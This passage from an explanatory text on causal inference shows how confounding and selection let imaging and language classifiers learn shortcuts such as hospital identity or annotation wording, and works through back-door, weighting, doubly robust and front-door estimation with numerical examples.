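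A network can easily identify the hospital from an X-ray. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital.

In the notation of the linear model, the hospital is Z, its marks on the image are X, and the pneumonia label is Y. The hospital affected the label in two ways. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, so its patients were probably sicker. Its labelling software also counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so part of the hospital's effect was on how cases were recorded, not on who had pneumonia. The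 shadow that pneumonia leaves on an X-ray is a different sort of input because the disease causes it. A diagnostic model can rely on this arrow from Y to X at another hospital, but not on the first hospital's marks.

To check that the network was exploiting the difference between hospitals, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

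| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on both training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on, but all four unbalanced networks did worse than the balanced one on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia and the interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. But the internal gain is far too large to be due to chance, and the team produced it by changing only the mixture of X-rays.

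The dependence between hospital and diagnosis in the five training sets comes from selection and is not, strictly speaking, confounding. The researchers picked X-rays according to both, which makes entry into the dataset a common effect of the two. The original difference in prevalence comes from how the hospitals work. The networks exploited both associations in the same way, as one would expect from a procedure that fits P(y|x). The distinction still matters to users, because a confounded association lasts as long as the hospitals keep their habits and can be useful for forecasting there, while one created only by how the dataset was assembled disappears when the model is used on other data, even from the same hospitals.

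The confounded association was of little use to a doctor, who works in one hospital, where Z is constant, and so gets a model with an AUC of 0.805 or 0.733 rather than 0.931. Settings can also differ within a hospital. At Mount Sinai, the networks distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one department's images with inverted colours. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

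More recent networks have the same difficulty. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven architectures on each of four large public collections, three American and one Spanish, and tested every model on all four. They used only one X-ray view because the view itself is a known source of differences. DenseNet161, often the strongest architecture when tested on the collection it was trained on, had AUCs, averaged over the findings, of 0.848 to 0.944 on that collection and 0.478 to 0.814 on the others. A separate classifier identified each image's source collection with almost perfect accuracy.

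That fall is only an upper limit on the drop that shortcuts could have caused. The collections also differ in their labelling software, in how their curators shrank the images and adjusted the contrast, and in their patients. A network can fail on unfamiliar images without having relied on a shared cause, and an AUC of about 0.5 suggests that kind of failure. Some collections are also easier than others. ResNet101 trained on CheXpert, the Stanford collection, scored 0.816 on CheXpert images and 0.880 on the Spanish ones. Zech and colleagues' five mixtures are weaker evidence about real hospitals but much better evidence about the cause, since only one thing varied.

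### Information in the input and information in use

Confounding needs two links, from Z to X and from Z to Y, and many studies establish only one. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) studied brain scans from six centres in an autism research collection. Rahbar shrank each scan to a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 points and used a simple classifier, with no neural network, to identify the centre. The classifier scored 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicting the person's sex from the same images gave a score of only 0.33. The centre could be identified as well from networks with random weights as from networks trained on tens of thousands of scans, so the information comes from the scans rather than from training.

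The centres might have recruited different people, so the scans could differ for reasons other than the machine. When Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the networks' output, the score for identifying the centre kept at least 95% of its value. Unrecorded differences, such as how much people moved in the scanner, could still contribute. The study is strong evidence that Z marks X. It did not measure whether any diagnosis got worse at a new centre, and if autism were equally common at all the centres, a classifier would gain nothing from knowing the centre. More generally, a feature's presence inside a model is necessary for a shortcut but does not prove that the model uses it (*Weight Space Correlation Analysis*, 2025).

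Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, tested whether disease classifiers use the age and sex information in the internal features of six foundation models, which are large networks trained on many images and then reused for different tasks. Sharma applied the models to photographs of the retina and to chest X-rays. Age is a plausible common cause in the retinal data because it changes the look of the retina and makes glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, much more common. Sharma found the directions in each model's features that correspond to age and sex, removed them, retrained a simple disease classifier on what remained, and measured the change in AUC. It fell in all twelve combinations of model and task, by as much as 0.090 for glaucoma in PAPILA, a Spanish collection of 420 eyes.

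That loss has two possible explanations. The classifier may treat old-looking eyes as diseased because the diseased patients in the data tend to be old. Or glaucoma may itself change the eye in some of the same ways as ageing, so that removing age also removes real signs of disease. To tell these apart, Sharma paired each diseased patient with a healthy one of nearly the same age, and for the larger collections also of the same sex, then repeated the removal of age on the pairs. Within pairs, age no longer predicts the diagnosis, so a shortcut based on age should stop helping while real signs of disease should still help. After matching, the loss disappeared or fell below 0.005, the smallest difference the test can detect. On chest X-rays, matching by age alone left a small loss for an enlarged heart, and matching by sex as well removed it.

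The test does not quite support the conclusion that all twelve losses come from shortcuts. When Sharma added an artificial resemblance between disease and ageing to the features, the removal lowered AUC by 0.125, and the matched test recovered only 0.007 of that loss. The retrained classifier had rebuilt most of the missing signal from correlated features, much as X₁ helped predict Z in the two-input regression. The test could therefore miss a modest overlap between disease and ageing.

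PAPILA also mixes confounding with selection. Glaucoma patients are older than other people everywhere, but recruitment also contributed to the age gap between PAPILA's patients and its healthy volunteers. Sharma reproduced this in ODIR-5K, a larger collection, by deliberately choosing younger controls. The age gap between patients and controls grew from 5.3 to 9.3 years, and for one model the drop in performance from removing age and sex rose from 0.030 to 0.058. In a clinic, the natural part of the age gap would remain, but the part that came from recruitment would not.

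Sharma fine-tuned RETFound, a model pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images, on the PAPILA photographs. Its AUC stayed at about 0.83, but among healthy eyes the correlation between the glaucoma score and the patient's age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, so healthy old people became more likely to get a false alarm. Testing on age-matched eyes lowered the AUC by about 0.10, compared with 0.04 before fine-tuning. On ODIR-5K, the same procedure raised the AUC from 0.827 to 0.91, and the gain held among age-matched eyes. ODIR-5K is both larger and less confounded than PAPILA, and the experiment can't show which difference prevented the problem.

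Matching requires a record of Z. Without one, a tester can still compare a model's results on cases that differ in X but have the same Y. In *Beyond Calibration*, Raythatha, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested models that detect bowel injuries on CT scans of accident victims. A hard blow to the abdomen can damage both the bowel and organs such as the liver, so the violence of the accident is a likely common cause Z, with liver damage as X and bowel damage as Y. The team compared patients with and without injuries to other organs, all of whom had intact bowels. The share of patients that foundation models correctly cleared was 50 to 51 percentage points lower in the group with other injuries. For models trained for the task, it was 12 to 41 points lower.

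No patient in either group had a bowel injury, so a difference in how common the injury was cannot explain the fall. Selection into the data is not an obvious explanation either. But the foundation models had not been trained for this task, and they may have responded to any abnormal abdomen rather than learned that the two injuries go together, though a surgeon deciding whether to operate would face the same false alarm in either case.

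### Shortcuts without a common cause

Some well-known shortcuts come purely from how a team collected its data. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* describes a risk in photoacoustic imaging, which makes pictures of tissue from the sound it emits when light heats it. Sensors age and laboratories update their software, so images taken in March differ slightly from images taken in September. If a team scans all its patients in spring and all its healthy volunteers in autumn, a model can use these differences to predict the diagnosis. The recruitment schedule creates this link between date and diagnosis, and scanning both groups in parallel would prevent it.

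Laboratories that digitise tissue samples run a similar risk when they scan collections with different mixtures of mild and severe cancer on different machines. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol for grading prostate biopsies, explains that results will be too optimistic if the validation data contain the same link between scanner and grade. If the data don't contain that link, a model that relies on the scanner will perform poorly. The deployment calculation has the same two outcomes, 80% when X and Z agree as before and 60% or 40% when they don't.

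In other cases the label causes the feature. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists chest drains among the documented shortcuts for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors insert the drain because they have found the collapse, so the arrow runs from Y to X. This shortcut may still work at another hospital, where doctors use drains too. Zech and colleagues point out that a model could generalise well this way and still be of little clinical use. It would miss the patients who need it most, those who have just arrived at the emergency department with a collapsed lung and no drain.

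The same problem occurs in text. In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues examined a large collection of sentence pairs that developers use to train and test language models on logical inference. To build it, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote three sentences for each: one that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. A classifier that saw only the workers' sentences, without the captions, chose the correct label of the three 67% of the time. Workers who had to write something false often used words such as "nobody" or "sleeping". The label was set before the sentence was written and influenced its wording, so again Y caused X. A model that relies on those words will do well on any test set the same workers wrote, but there is no reason to expect it to do well on sentences that people wrote for other purposes.

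## Adjusting for a common cause that was measured

If the dataset records the common cause, an analyst can compare cases that share its value. Take 2,000 cases from the mixed model with effect 0.2, in which X copies Z with flip probability 0.1, and suppose that the file now includes Z:

| | Cases | Cases with Y = 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1, X = 1 | 900 | 765 | 85% |
| Z = 1, X = 0 | 100 | 65 | 65% |
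| Z = 0, X = 1 | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Z = 0, X = 0 | 900 | 135 | 15% |

Without the Z column, the two X groups differ by 0.6, as in the running table. Among cases with the same Z, the difference is only 0.2.

To get from these shares to the result of setting X, write the joint distribution in the order in which the model generates the variables, and then intervene:

```
P(z, x, y)       = P(z) P(x|z) P(y|x,z)
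P(z, y | do(x))  = P(z) P(y|x,z)
P(y|do(x))       = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z)
```

The factor P(x|z) drops out because do(x) replaces the function that produced it. P(z) stays because X does not influence Z. P(y|x,z) stays because the intervention leaves f_Y alone and because, among cases with the same Z, X varies only through its own noise, which is independent of the noise in Y. The last line sums over z and is called the back-door formula. With the shares in the table,

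```
P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.60
P(Y=1|do(X=0)) = 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.40
```

These are the probabilities that the model's equations gave earlier, but the analyst has now calculated them from counts. This method assumes that X and Y have no common cause besides Z, which the analyst cannot confirm from the counts. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability, exchangeability or unconfoundedness, and Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, describes it as fundamentally untestable.

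### Choosing the variables

Pearl's back-door criterion determines which sets of variables are safe to adjust for. A set qualifies if it contains no descendant of X and blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. As *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) explains, such a set blocks all the spurious paths, leaves the causal ones alone and opens no new spurious ones. The formula then holds with z running over all combinations of values of the variables in the set.

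The analyst need not record every common cause. Cunningham, in the textbook chapter *Directed Acyclic Graphs*, takes college education as X and earnings as Y, with three back-door paths:

```
X ← family income → Y
X ← parental education → family income → Y
X ← background → parental education → family income → Y
```

Background stands for ability, family environment and other things that datasets rarely contain. Income lies on all three paths and is not a collider on any of them, so adjusting for income is enough. In a simulation of 10,000 people with a true effect of 2, a regression of earnings on college alone gave a coefficient of 2.758, and adding income brought it to 1.995. This relies on the assumption that background has no direct effect on earnings. Many economists believe that ability affects earnings directly. If so, the path X ← background → Y bypasses income and the adjusted estimate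 is still confounded.

When several sets qualify, they can differ in how much they cost to measure and how precise they make the estimate. In another of Cunningham's simulations, the true effect was 1,000. Adjusting for a variable that influences only X gave the right answer on average, with a standard deviation of 22 across repeated samples. Adjusting instead for the two causes of Y further back on the same paths reduced the standard deviation to 0.1, because those causes also accounted for most of the variation in Y.

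The criterion is sufficient but slightly too strict. It excludes every descendant of X, including a side effect that has no connection to Y, even though adjusting for it does no harm. Shpitser's adjustment criterion covers such cases and, according to *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026), completely characterises the valid adjustment sets.

### Overlap

The formula needs P(y|x,z) for every z that occurs, so each value of Z must include cases with X = 1 and cases with X = 0:

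```
0 < P(X=1|Z=z) < 1   for every z with P(z) > 0
```

This is the overlap condition, also called positivity. The model in which a coin Z determines X violates it because no case has Z = 1 and X = 0, so adjusting for Z is impossible even with perfect records.

A regression can hide the problem. Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, imagines a prenatal programme that only tertiary hospitals (the large specialist ones) have adopted and that has no effect in them. A regression that controls for hospital type would estimate an effect of zero, and a reader would conclude that the programme does nothing anywhere. But the data contain no information about the programme's effect in other hospitals, so applying the estimate to them is an extrapolation.

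Tjandra and colleagues recommend checking overlap by training a model to predict X from the adjustment variables and by asking the people who assign the treatment. If the model predicts X very well, there is little overlap. Poor predictions are reassuring only if the model was good enough to find a relationship. Adding variables to make unconfoundedness (no hidden common causes) more plausible also makes X easier to predict, which reduces overlap. With enough variables, almost nobody has a comparable counterpart who got the other treatment.

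### Three ways to compute the estimate

A table with four rows is enough to adjust for one binary Z. With thirty variables, most combinations of values occur once or never, so the analyst has to fit a model.

*Outcome regression* models the mean of Y, μ(x,z), as a function of X and Z. The analyst fits the model to the data, predicts Y for every case with X set to 1 and again with X set to 0, keeping the case's own Z, and averages the differences. In a linear model without interactions, this average is the coefficient of X, but the model assumes that the effect is the same at every value of Z and that the relationships are linear. Ding mainly objects that the answer can depend heavily on the choice of model, which also tempts researchers to try many models and publish the one they like.

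Ding illustrates this with survey data on American school meal programmes and children's body mass index (BMI). Participants had a BMI 0.53 higher than other children. This apparent effect of school meals disappeared in regressions that controlled for age, family income, food stamps and similar variables. The estimated difference was 0.06 without interactions and −0.02 with them, each with a standard error of about 0.23.

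*Inverse probability weighting* models X instead of Y. Let e(z) be P(X=1|Z=z), which Rosenbaum and Rubin named the propensity score in 1983. Among cases with Z = z, a share e(z) has X = 1, so if each of them counts 1/e(z) times, together they stand in for all the cases with that z. In symbols,

```
E[XY/e(Z)] = Σ_z P(z) · e(z) · P(Y=1|X=1,z) / e(z) = Σ_z P(Y=1|X=1,z) P(z)
```

which is the back-door formula again. In the table, e(1) = 0.9 and e(0) = 0.1, and cases with X = 0 get the weight 1/(1 − e(z)):

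```
X = 1:  (765/0.9 + 35/0.1) / 2000 = (850 + 350) / 2000 = 0.60
X = 0:  (65/0.1 + 135/0.9) / 2000 = (650 + 150) / 2000 = 0.40
```

The 35 cases with Y = 1 in the small group each count ten times. One more such case would move the estimate by 0.005, nine times as much as one more in the large group. If the estimated probabilities come close to 0 or 1, a few cases can dominate the result.

In the school meal data, plain weighting gave an effect on BMI of −1.52 with a standard error of 0.50, which is apparently significant but far from every other estimate. This happened because the weights in the two groups do not add up to exactly the same total. With BMI values around 20, a 5% mismatch shifts the estimate by one unit. Dividing by the sum of the weights in each group changed the estimate to −0.16. Many analysts also truncate the probabilities. Limiting them to between 0.1 and 0.9 moved the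 plain estimate from −1.52 to −0.71, so the result depends on a cut-off that the data do not determine.

*Doubly robust estimation* combines the two. It starts from the outcome model's predictions and uses the weights to correct them by the errors the model makes on observed cases. For X = 1, it averages

```
μ̂(1,Z) + X · (Y − μ̂(1,Z)) / ê(Z)
```

over all cases, where hats mark fitted models. Suppose that the outcome model is bad, and is in fact the predictor from the running table, which ignores Z and gives 0.8 for X = 1 and 0.2 for X = 0. With the right weights, the correction repairs it:

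```
X = 1:  0.8 + [(765 − 720)/0.9 + (35 − 80)/0.1] / 2000 = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60
X = 0:  0.2 + [(65 − 20)/0.1 + (135 − 180)/0.9] / 2000 = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.40
```

If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average to zero in every row of the table and the wrong weights have nothing to act on. If both are wrong, say with ê = 0.5 for everyone, the estimates stay at 0.8 and 0.2. Ding's proof gives the error for X = 1 as

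```
average over Z of  [e(Z) − ê(Z)] / ê(Z)  ×  [μ(1,Z) − μ̂(1,Z)]
```

The bias of a doubly robust estimate is a product of the errors in its outcome model and its treatment model, so it is zero when either model is right. If each model is off by about 10%, the estimate is off by about 1%.

The method suits machine learning because of this product. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) applies it to average effects in observational data, and *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes the two biases it has to deal with. The first arises because flexible learners smooth or shrink their predictions to avoid fitting noise, so the predictions are always somewhat wrong. Outcome regression or weighting alone passes this error on to the effect estimate, but the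 product form makes the resulting bias small. The second is overfitting bias, which arises because a model's errors on the cases that trained it are related to the noise in those cases. To avoid this, the analyst uses cross-fitting, which means splitting the data into, say, ten parts, fitting both models on nine of them, computing the corrected values for the tenth, repeating this for every part and averaging over all cases.

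Ahrens and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on 9,915 American households, with eligibility for a workplace pension plan as X and net financial assets as Y. They drew new treatments and outcomes from fitted models, so they knew the true effect was about $6,889. All the estimators used random forests. Over 10,000 repetitions, the average error was $47 for the doubly robust estimator with cross-fitting and $142 without it. Even with cross-fitting, the average error was $595 for outcome regression and $756 for weighting. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94.5% of the time for the doubly robust estimator with cross-fitting, compared with 83% for regression and 85% for weighting. They advise against using weighting alone with generic machine learning.

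The guarantees require both models to approach the truth fast enough as the sample grows. No known method does this for an arbitrary function of many variables, so the choice of learner can matter. In a reanalysis of hospital admissions and patients' medical spending, the estimate for one group was 937 with random forests and 2,534 with simple parametric models in the same kind of formula, with standard errors of just over 400. None of these estimators helps if the back-door formula is wrong for the graph.

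### Variables that adjustment should leave alone

Adjusting for every available variable is unsafe because some may be mediators, variables through which X affects Y. The fork X ← M → Y and the chain X → M → Y produced the same three-way table, so adjusting for M gives an effect of 0 in both. That is correct for the fork, but in the chain the effect is 0.6 and runs entirely through M, so adjusting for M removes all of it. If X also affected Y by other routes, the adjustment would remove only the part that runs through M.

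Tjandra and colleagues recommend adjusting only for variables measured before the treatment, to avoid including mediators. They also mention a similar mistake that this rule doesn't prevent, in which analysts adjust for the strength of a dose as if it were a confounder. Dose strength is part of the treatment, so adjusting for it removes the effect.

Measuring early does not protect against colliders either. Suppose that patients who live near a large hospital (N) are more likely to get a treatment X, and that hereditary risk (R) worsens the disease Y. Both living nearby and having a family history make it more likely that a patient had a scan (W) years before. The graph is X ← N → W ← R → Y. The treatment has no effect, and since W is a collider, the path is blocked and the raw comparison is correct. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) uses the same structure to show how adjustment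 can create bias. In a linear version with independent variables of variance 1,

```
X = N + E,   Y = R + F,   W = N + R + G

coefficient of X without W:  Cov(X,Y) / Var(X) = 0
coefficient of X with W:     (3 × 0 − 1 × 1) / (2 × 3 − 1²) = −0.2
```

Among patients with the same scan history, those who live near the hospital tend to have less hereditary risk, so the useless treatment appears to help. Adjusting for N or R as well would block the path again. But W looks like a confounder because it precedes X and Y and is correlated with both. A procedure that selects control variables by how well they predict X and Y will readily choose it, a danger that *Double Machine Learning and Automated Confounder Selection* (2021) describes. Excluding W requires knowledge of the arrows in the causal graph.

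### A badly measured Z

Now suppose that the analyst has the right variable but the records contain errors. In the mixed model, let Z\* be a copy of Z in which 20% of the entries are wrong at random. Adjusting for Z\* compares cases with the same record, but the true Z still differs between the X groups:

```
P(Z=1 | X=1, Z*=1) = 0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.973
P(Z=1 | X=0, Z*=1) = 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.308

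adjusted difference = 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.973 − 0.308) = 0.53
```

By symmetry, the difference is the same for Z\* = 0. The raw association is 0.6 and the true effect is 0.2, so adjusting for a record that is right 80% of the time removes only a sixth of the confounding. This is because X agrees with Z in 90% of cases and so predicts Z better than the record does. When Z\* = 1 but X = 0, the record is usually wrong. The adjusted difference would be 0.36 with 5% errors in the record, and still 0.24 with 1% errors.

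For linear models with Z\* = Z + ε, where ε is independent noise, *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) gives the remaining bias exactly:

```
bias = c · Var(ε) · (slope of X on Z*) / (variance of X that Z* leaves unexplained)
```

The bias grows with the effect c of Z on Y and with the noise in the record. It also grows with the strength of the link between Z\* and X, if the unexplained variance stays the same. So a recorded variable that strongly predicts treatment is a warning sign if it only roughly measures what drove the decision. In the linear example with b = c = 1, confounding adds 0.5 to the slope, and adjusting for a record whose noise has a quarter of the variance of Z still leaves a bias of 0.17.

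Errors in Z leave in place an association that the analyst believes is gone, whereas errors in X and Y can hide a real effect even when there is no confounding. In Labrecque's example, which has no confounding, a prenatal programme reduces neonatal deaths from 2.6 to 2.3 per 1,000 births. If the data put 10 of the 50 hospitals in each group in the wrong group, the difference shrinks from 0.3 to 0.18. If hospitals also record some deaths as stillbirths, 5% with the programme and 10% without, it shrinks further to 0.09.

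### Dividing the confounding among recorded variables

*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each variable contributed to an adjustment for many variables. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total among players according to each player's average contribution over all the orders in which they could join. Here the players are the recorded variables, and the total is the difference between the raw comparison and the fully adjusted one. In the mixed model, with only Z recorded, Z would get the whole difference, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

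Unlike ordinary importance scores for a predictive model, the method can separate confounders from variables that predict only the treatment or only the outcome. In ten simulation runs with 17 variables, the five confounders ranked highest every time. With data from a randomised HIV trial, the values were close to zero, as expected when treatment is assigned at random. In a study of heart catheters in intensive care, a score for the severity of acute illness ranked among the main confounders, and the patients' ID numbers, which the team included as a check, had values near zero. A variable with a value of zero may still be a confounder, however, because contributions with opposite signs can cancel.

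The more serious limit is in how Brockschmidt and colleagues define bias. They measure it relative to adjustment for all recorded variables, so the bias left after full adjustment is zero by definition, and the method cannot detect a hidden common cause. If the file contained only the faulty record Z\*, the method would attribute 0.07 to confounding and count the other 0.33 as effect. The full set of recorded variables must also be valid for adjustment. In the scan example, the raw comparison gives the correct 0 and full adjustment gives −0.2, so the method would attribute 0.2 of confounding to the scan, although the adjustment itself created that difference.

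### Mechanical ventilation in intensive care

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026), in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, found a case in which adjustment visibly fails. They used three intensive-care databases, MIMIC-III, AUMCdb and SICdb, to estimate the effect of mechanical ventilation (X) on death in hospital (Y) among patients who were ventilated, known as the effect on the treated. They adjusted for age, sex, physiological signals and the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. In all three databases the estimated average effect was strongly above zero, so ventilation appeared to increase deaths among the patients who received it.

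Doctors ventilate patients who cannot breathe adequately on their own, and Plečko and colleagues call the result a "near-certain signature" of unrecorded common causes. They base this conclusion on medical knowledge about ventilation, because the estimates alone are equally consistent with harm. If a treatment's benefit were in doubt, an analyst could not tell from the same numbers whether it helped or harmed patients, but could still calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain them.

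Their proposal for finding the missing causes relies on the fact that a hidden cause can affect the treatment decision only if the clinician who made it had access to that cause in some form. Few clinicians could list all the unrecorded causes of ventilation and death, but they may be able to explain why one patient got a ventilator and another did not. The design therefore presents a treated and an untreated patient side by side. If both have a SOFA score of 5, the score cannot explain the decision. It is an even worse explanation if the untreated patient scored 10. In either case, the clinician has to mention something else, such as visible difficulty breathing.

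Researchers can match pairs on all the recorded variables, match them only on the estimated probability of treatment, or choose pairs in which the treated patient looks no sicker than the untreated one on any recorded measure. The theory behind exact matching needs two assumptions. Treatment must never become less likely as a hidden factor increases, and the hidden factors must tend to rise together among patients with the same records. Under these conditions, the treated patient in a pair tends to have higher values of the hidden factors. This can fail without the second assumption. In one counterexample, two hidden factors almost never occur together and only one of them affects treatment. The other is present in 12% of treated patients and 88% of untreated ones. Comparing pairs in which the treated patient looks no sicker also requires that recorded and hidden severity are not too closely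 related.

Plečko and colleagues tested the design on partly artificial data. They took 12 recorded variables from real MIMIC-III patients and extracted ten further conditions, such as pneumonia and heart failure, from the clinical notes to serve as hidden causes. Then they generated treatments and deaths from a model in which ventilation lowers the risk of death. Pairs matched on the recorded variables and pairs in which the treated patient looked healthier were the most likely to reveal a true hidden cause, and random pairs were the least likely. The test used a simulated expert instead of clinicians. This expert identifies every difference between two patients and picks one explanation at random, so the test shows that the matching works if the expert's answers are good.

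For the real ventilation decisions, the team again used a language model in place of the clinician, training it to predict ventilation from the records and notes. They formed 2,000 matched pairs and deleted one medical concept at a time from the treated patient's notes. A concept became a candidate if deleting it lowered the predicted probability of ventilation by more than one percentage point. The team judged 17 of the 20 most frequent candidates to be clinically plausible, including fluid around the lungs, pneumonia and low oxygen.

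Adjusting for these indicators barely changed the estimate. Including lung conditions and signs of infection lowered it slightly, adding bleeding, injuries and heart disease raised it again, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Plečko and colleagues suspect that the notes are too patchy, since they mention even highly relevant conditions for only a minority of patients. The indicators would then be faulty records like those in the mixed model, where adjustment still left 0.53 of an association of 0.6. Alternatively, the notes may never have included the decisive causes. The design cannot show which explanation is right, because it does not establish that any particular candidate is a confounder.

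## Recovering the effect with mediators, instruments and proxies

The back-door formula sums over the common cause Z, so it can't be used if nobody recorded Z. With data on only X and Y, the effect is not identifiable, even if the analyst is certain that the graph is mixed. The analyst needs to record something else whose place in the graph is known, such as a mediator M between X and Y, an instrument W that moves X from outside, or a pair of proxies S and T that reflect Z.

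```
front-door:   X → M → Y                with  X ← Z → Y
instrument:   W → X → Y                with  X ← Z → Y
proxies:      S ← Z → T,   X → Y       with  X ← Z → Y
```

All three designs depend on arrows that are absent from the graph, and the data cannot confirm that those arrows are absent.

### A mediator that Z does not touch

Pearl introduced front-door adjustment in 1995 with the example of smoking and lung cancer, as *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) recounts. A genetic predisposition might both lead people to smoke and give them cancer. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, the genes affect the tar only through smoking, and researchers can measure the tar. Then the effect of smoking is identifiable even if nobody knows which genes matter.

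The method estimates the two halves of the chain separately and joins them:

```
P(m|do(x)) = P(m|x)
P(y|do(m)) = Σ_x' P(y|x',m) P(x')
P(y|do(x)) = Σ_m P(m|do(x)) P(y|do(m))
           = Σ_m P(m|x) Σ_x' P(y|x',m) P(x')
```

The first line holds because X and M have no common cause, and the only non-causal path between them, X ← Z → Y ← M, is blocked at the collider Y. The second line holds because adjusting for X blocks the back-door path from M to Y, M ← X ← Z → Y. Here x' ranges over all values of X and is separate from x, the value set by the intervention. The third line holds because X affects Y only through M.

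For a numerical example, let X copy a fair coin Z with flip probability 0.1. Let M be 1 in 90% of cases with X = 1 and in 10% of cases with X = 0, and let Y be 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.3m + 0.5z. An analyst who cannot see Z would expect the following in 2,000 cases:

| | Cases | Cases with Y = 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, M = 1 | 900 | 765 | 85% |
| X = 1, M = 0 | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| X = 0, M = 1 | 100 | 45 | 45% |
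| X = 0, M = 0 | 900 | 135 | 15% |

Y is 1 in 82% of the cases with X = 1 and in 18% of those with X = 0, a naive difference of 0.64. The front-door formula gives

```
P(Y=1|do(M=1))  = 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.65
P(Y=1|do(M=0))  = 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.35

P(Y=1|do(X=1))  = 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.62
P(Y=1|do(X=0))  = 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.38
```

The difference is 0.24, which is the true effect, since X raises the probability of M by 0.8, M raises the probability of Y by 0.3, and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

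The data cannot verify the assumption that X affects Y only through M. Suppose instead that there is no Z, and that Y is 1 with probability 0.15 + 0.3m + 0.4x. This model gives the same four shares, 85%, 55%, 45% and 15%, but X also affects Y directly, so its total effect is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.64. The front-door formula would still give 0.24. For the same reason, the data cannot show that Z has no influence on M. *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (Guo, Benkeser and Nabi, 2023) develops tests of the front-door assumptions, but they require an extended model with further constraints, because the assumptions cannot be tested with X, M and Y alone.

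The formula also requires cases with X = 1 and X = 0 at every value of M. The example meets this condition because M and X differ in 200 cases. If every smoker had tar in the lungs and no non-smoker did, the analyst could not separate the effect of tar from the effect of the genes. So M must transmit the whole effect of X but also vary for reasons other than X, and few variables do both. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* describes the method as rare in empirical research and nearly absent from the social sciences.

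One medical team studied whether emergency services should wait for a mobile stroke unit, an ambulance equipped to treat strokes on the spot. Nobody had recorded how crews decided to wait, so the team used the time from dispatch to clot-dissolving treatment as the mediator. Another group estimated the effect of chronic pain on mortality through opioid prescriptions. Full mediation is doubtful there, because chronic pain can plausibly shorten life in other ways, such as by keeping people from exercising.

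Analysts can relax the conditions if they have data on more variables. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) gives a version that allows common causes of X and M, or of M and Y, as long as the dataset records them. If one of these common causes is hidden, *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) uses proxies for it.

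### Do-calculus and its limits

Each step in the front-door derivation replaced an expression containing "do" with a simpler one. Pearl's do-calculus, also from 1995, reduces all such steps to three rules. Take an expression P(y|do(x), …) that also mentions a variable V and some observed variables C. Each rule allows a change to V if Y and V are d-separated, given X and C, in an altered copy of the graph:

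| Rule | Change | Arrows to delete before checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drop the observation v | Those into X |
| 2 | Replace do(v) with the observation v, or the reverse | Those into X and those out of V |
| 3 | Drop do(v) | Those into X and those into V (if V is an ancestor of C, keep the arrows into V) |

The first line of the front-door derivation uses rule 2. After deleting the arrows out of X, the only path left between X and M runs through the collider Y, so M has the same distribution whether we set X or observe it. The third line uses rule 2 to replace the observation m with do(m), then rule 3 to drop do(x), because X has no influence on Y once M is fixed.

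In 2006, Huang and Valtorta, and independently Shpitser and Pearl, proved that the three rules are complete, meaning that if the graph and the observational distribution determine an effect, some sequence of the rules produces a formula for it. If no sequence does, two models exist with the same graph and the same observational distribution but different effects, as with the mixed graph when only X and Y are recorded.

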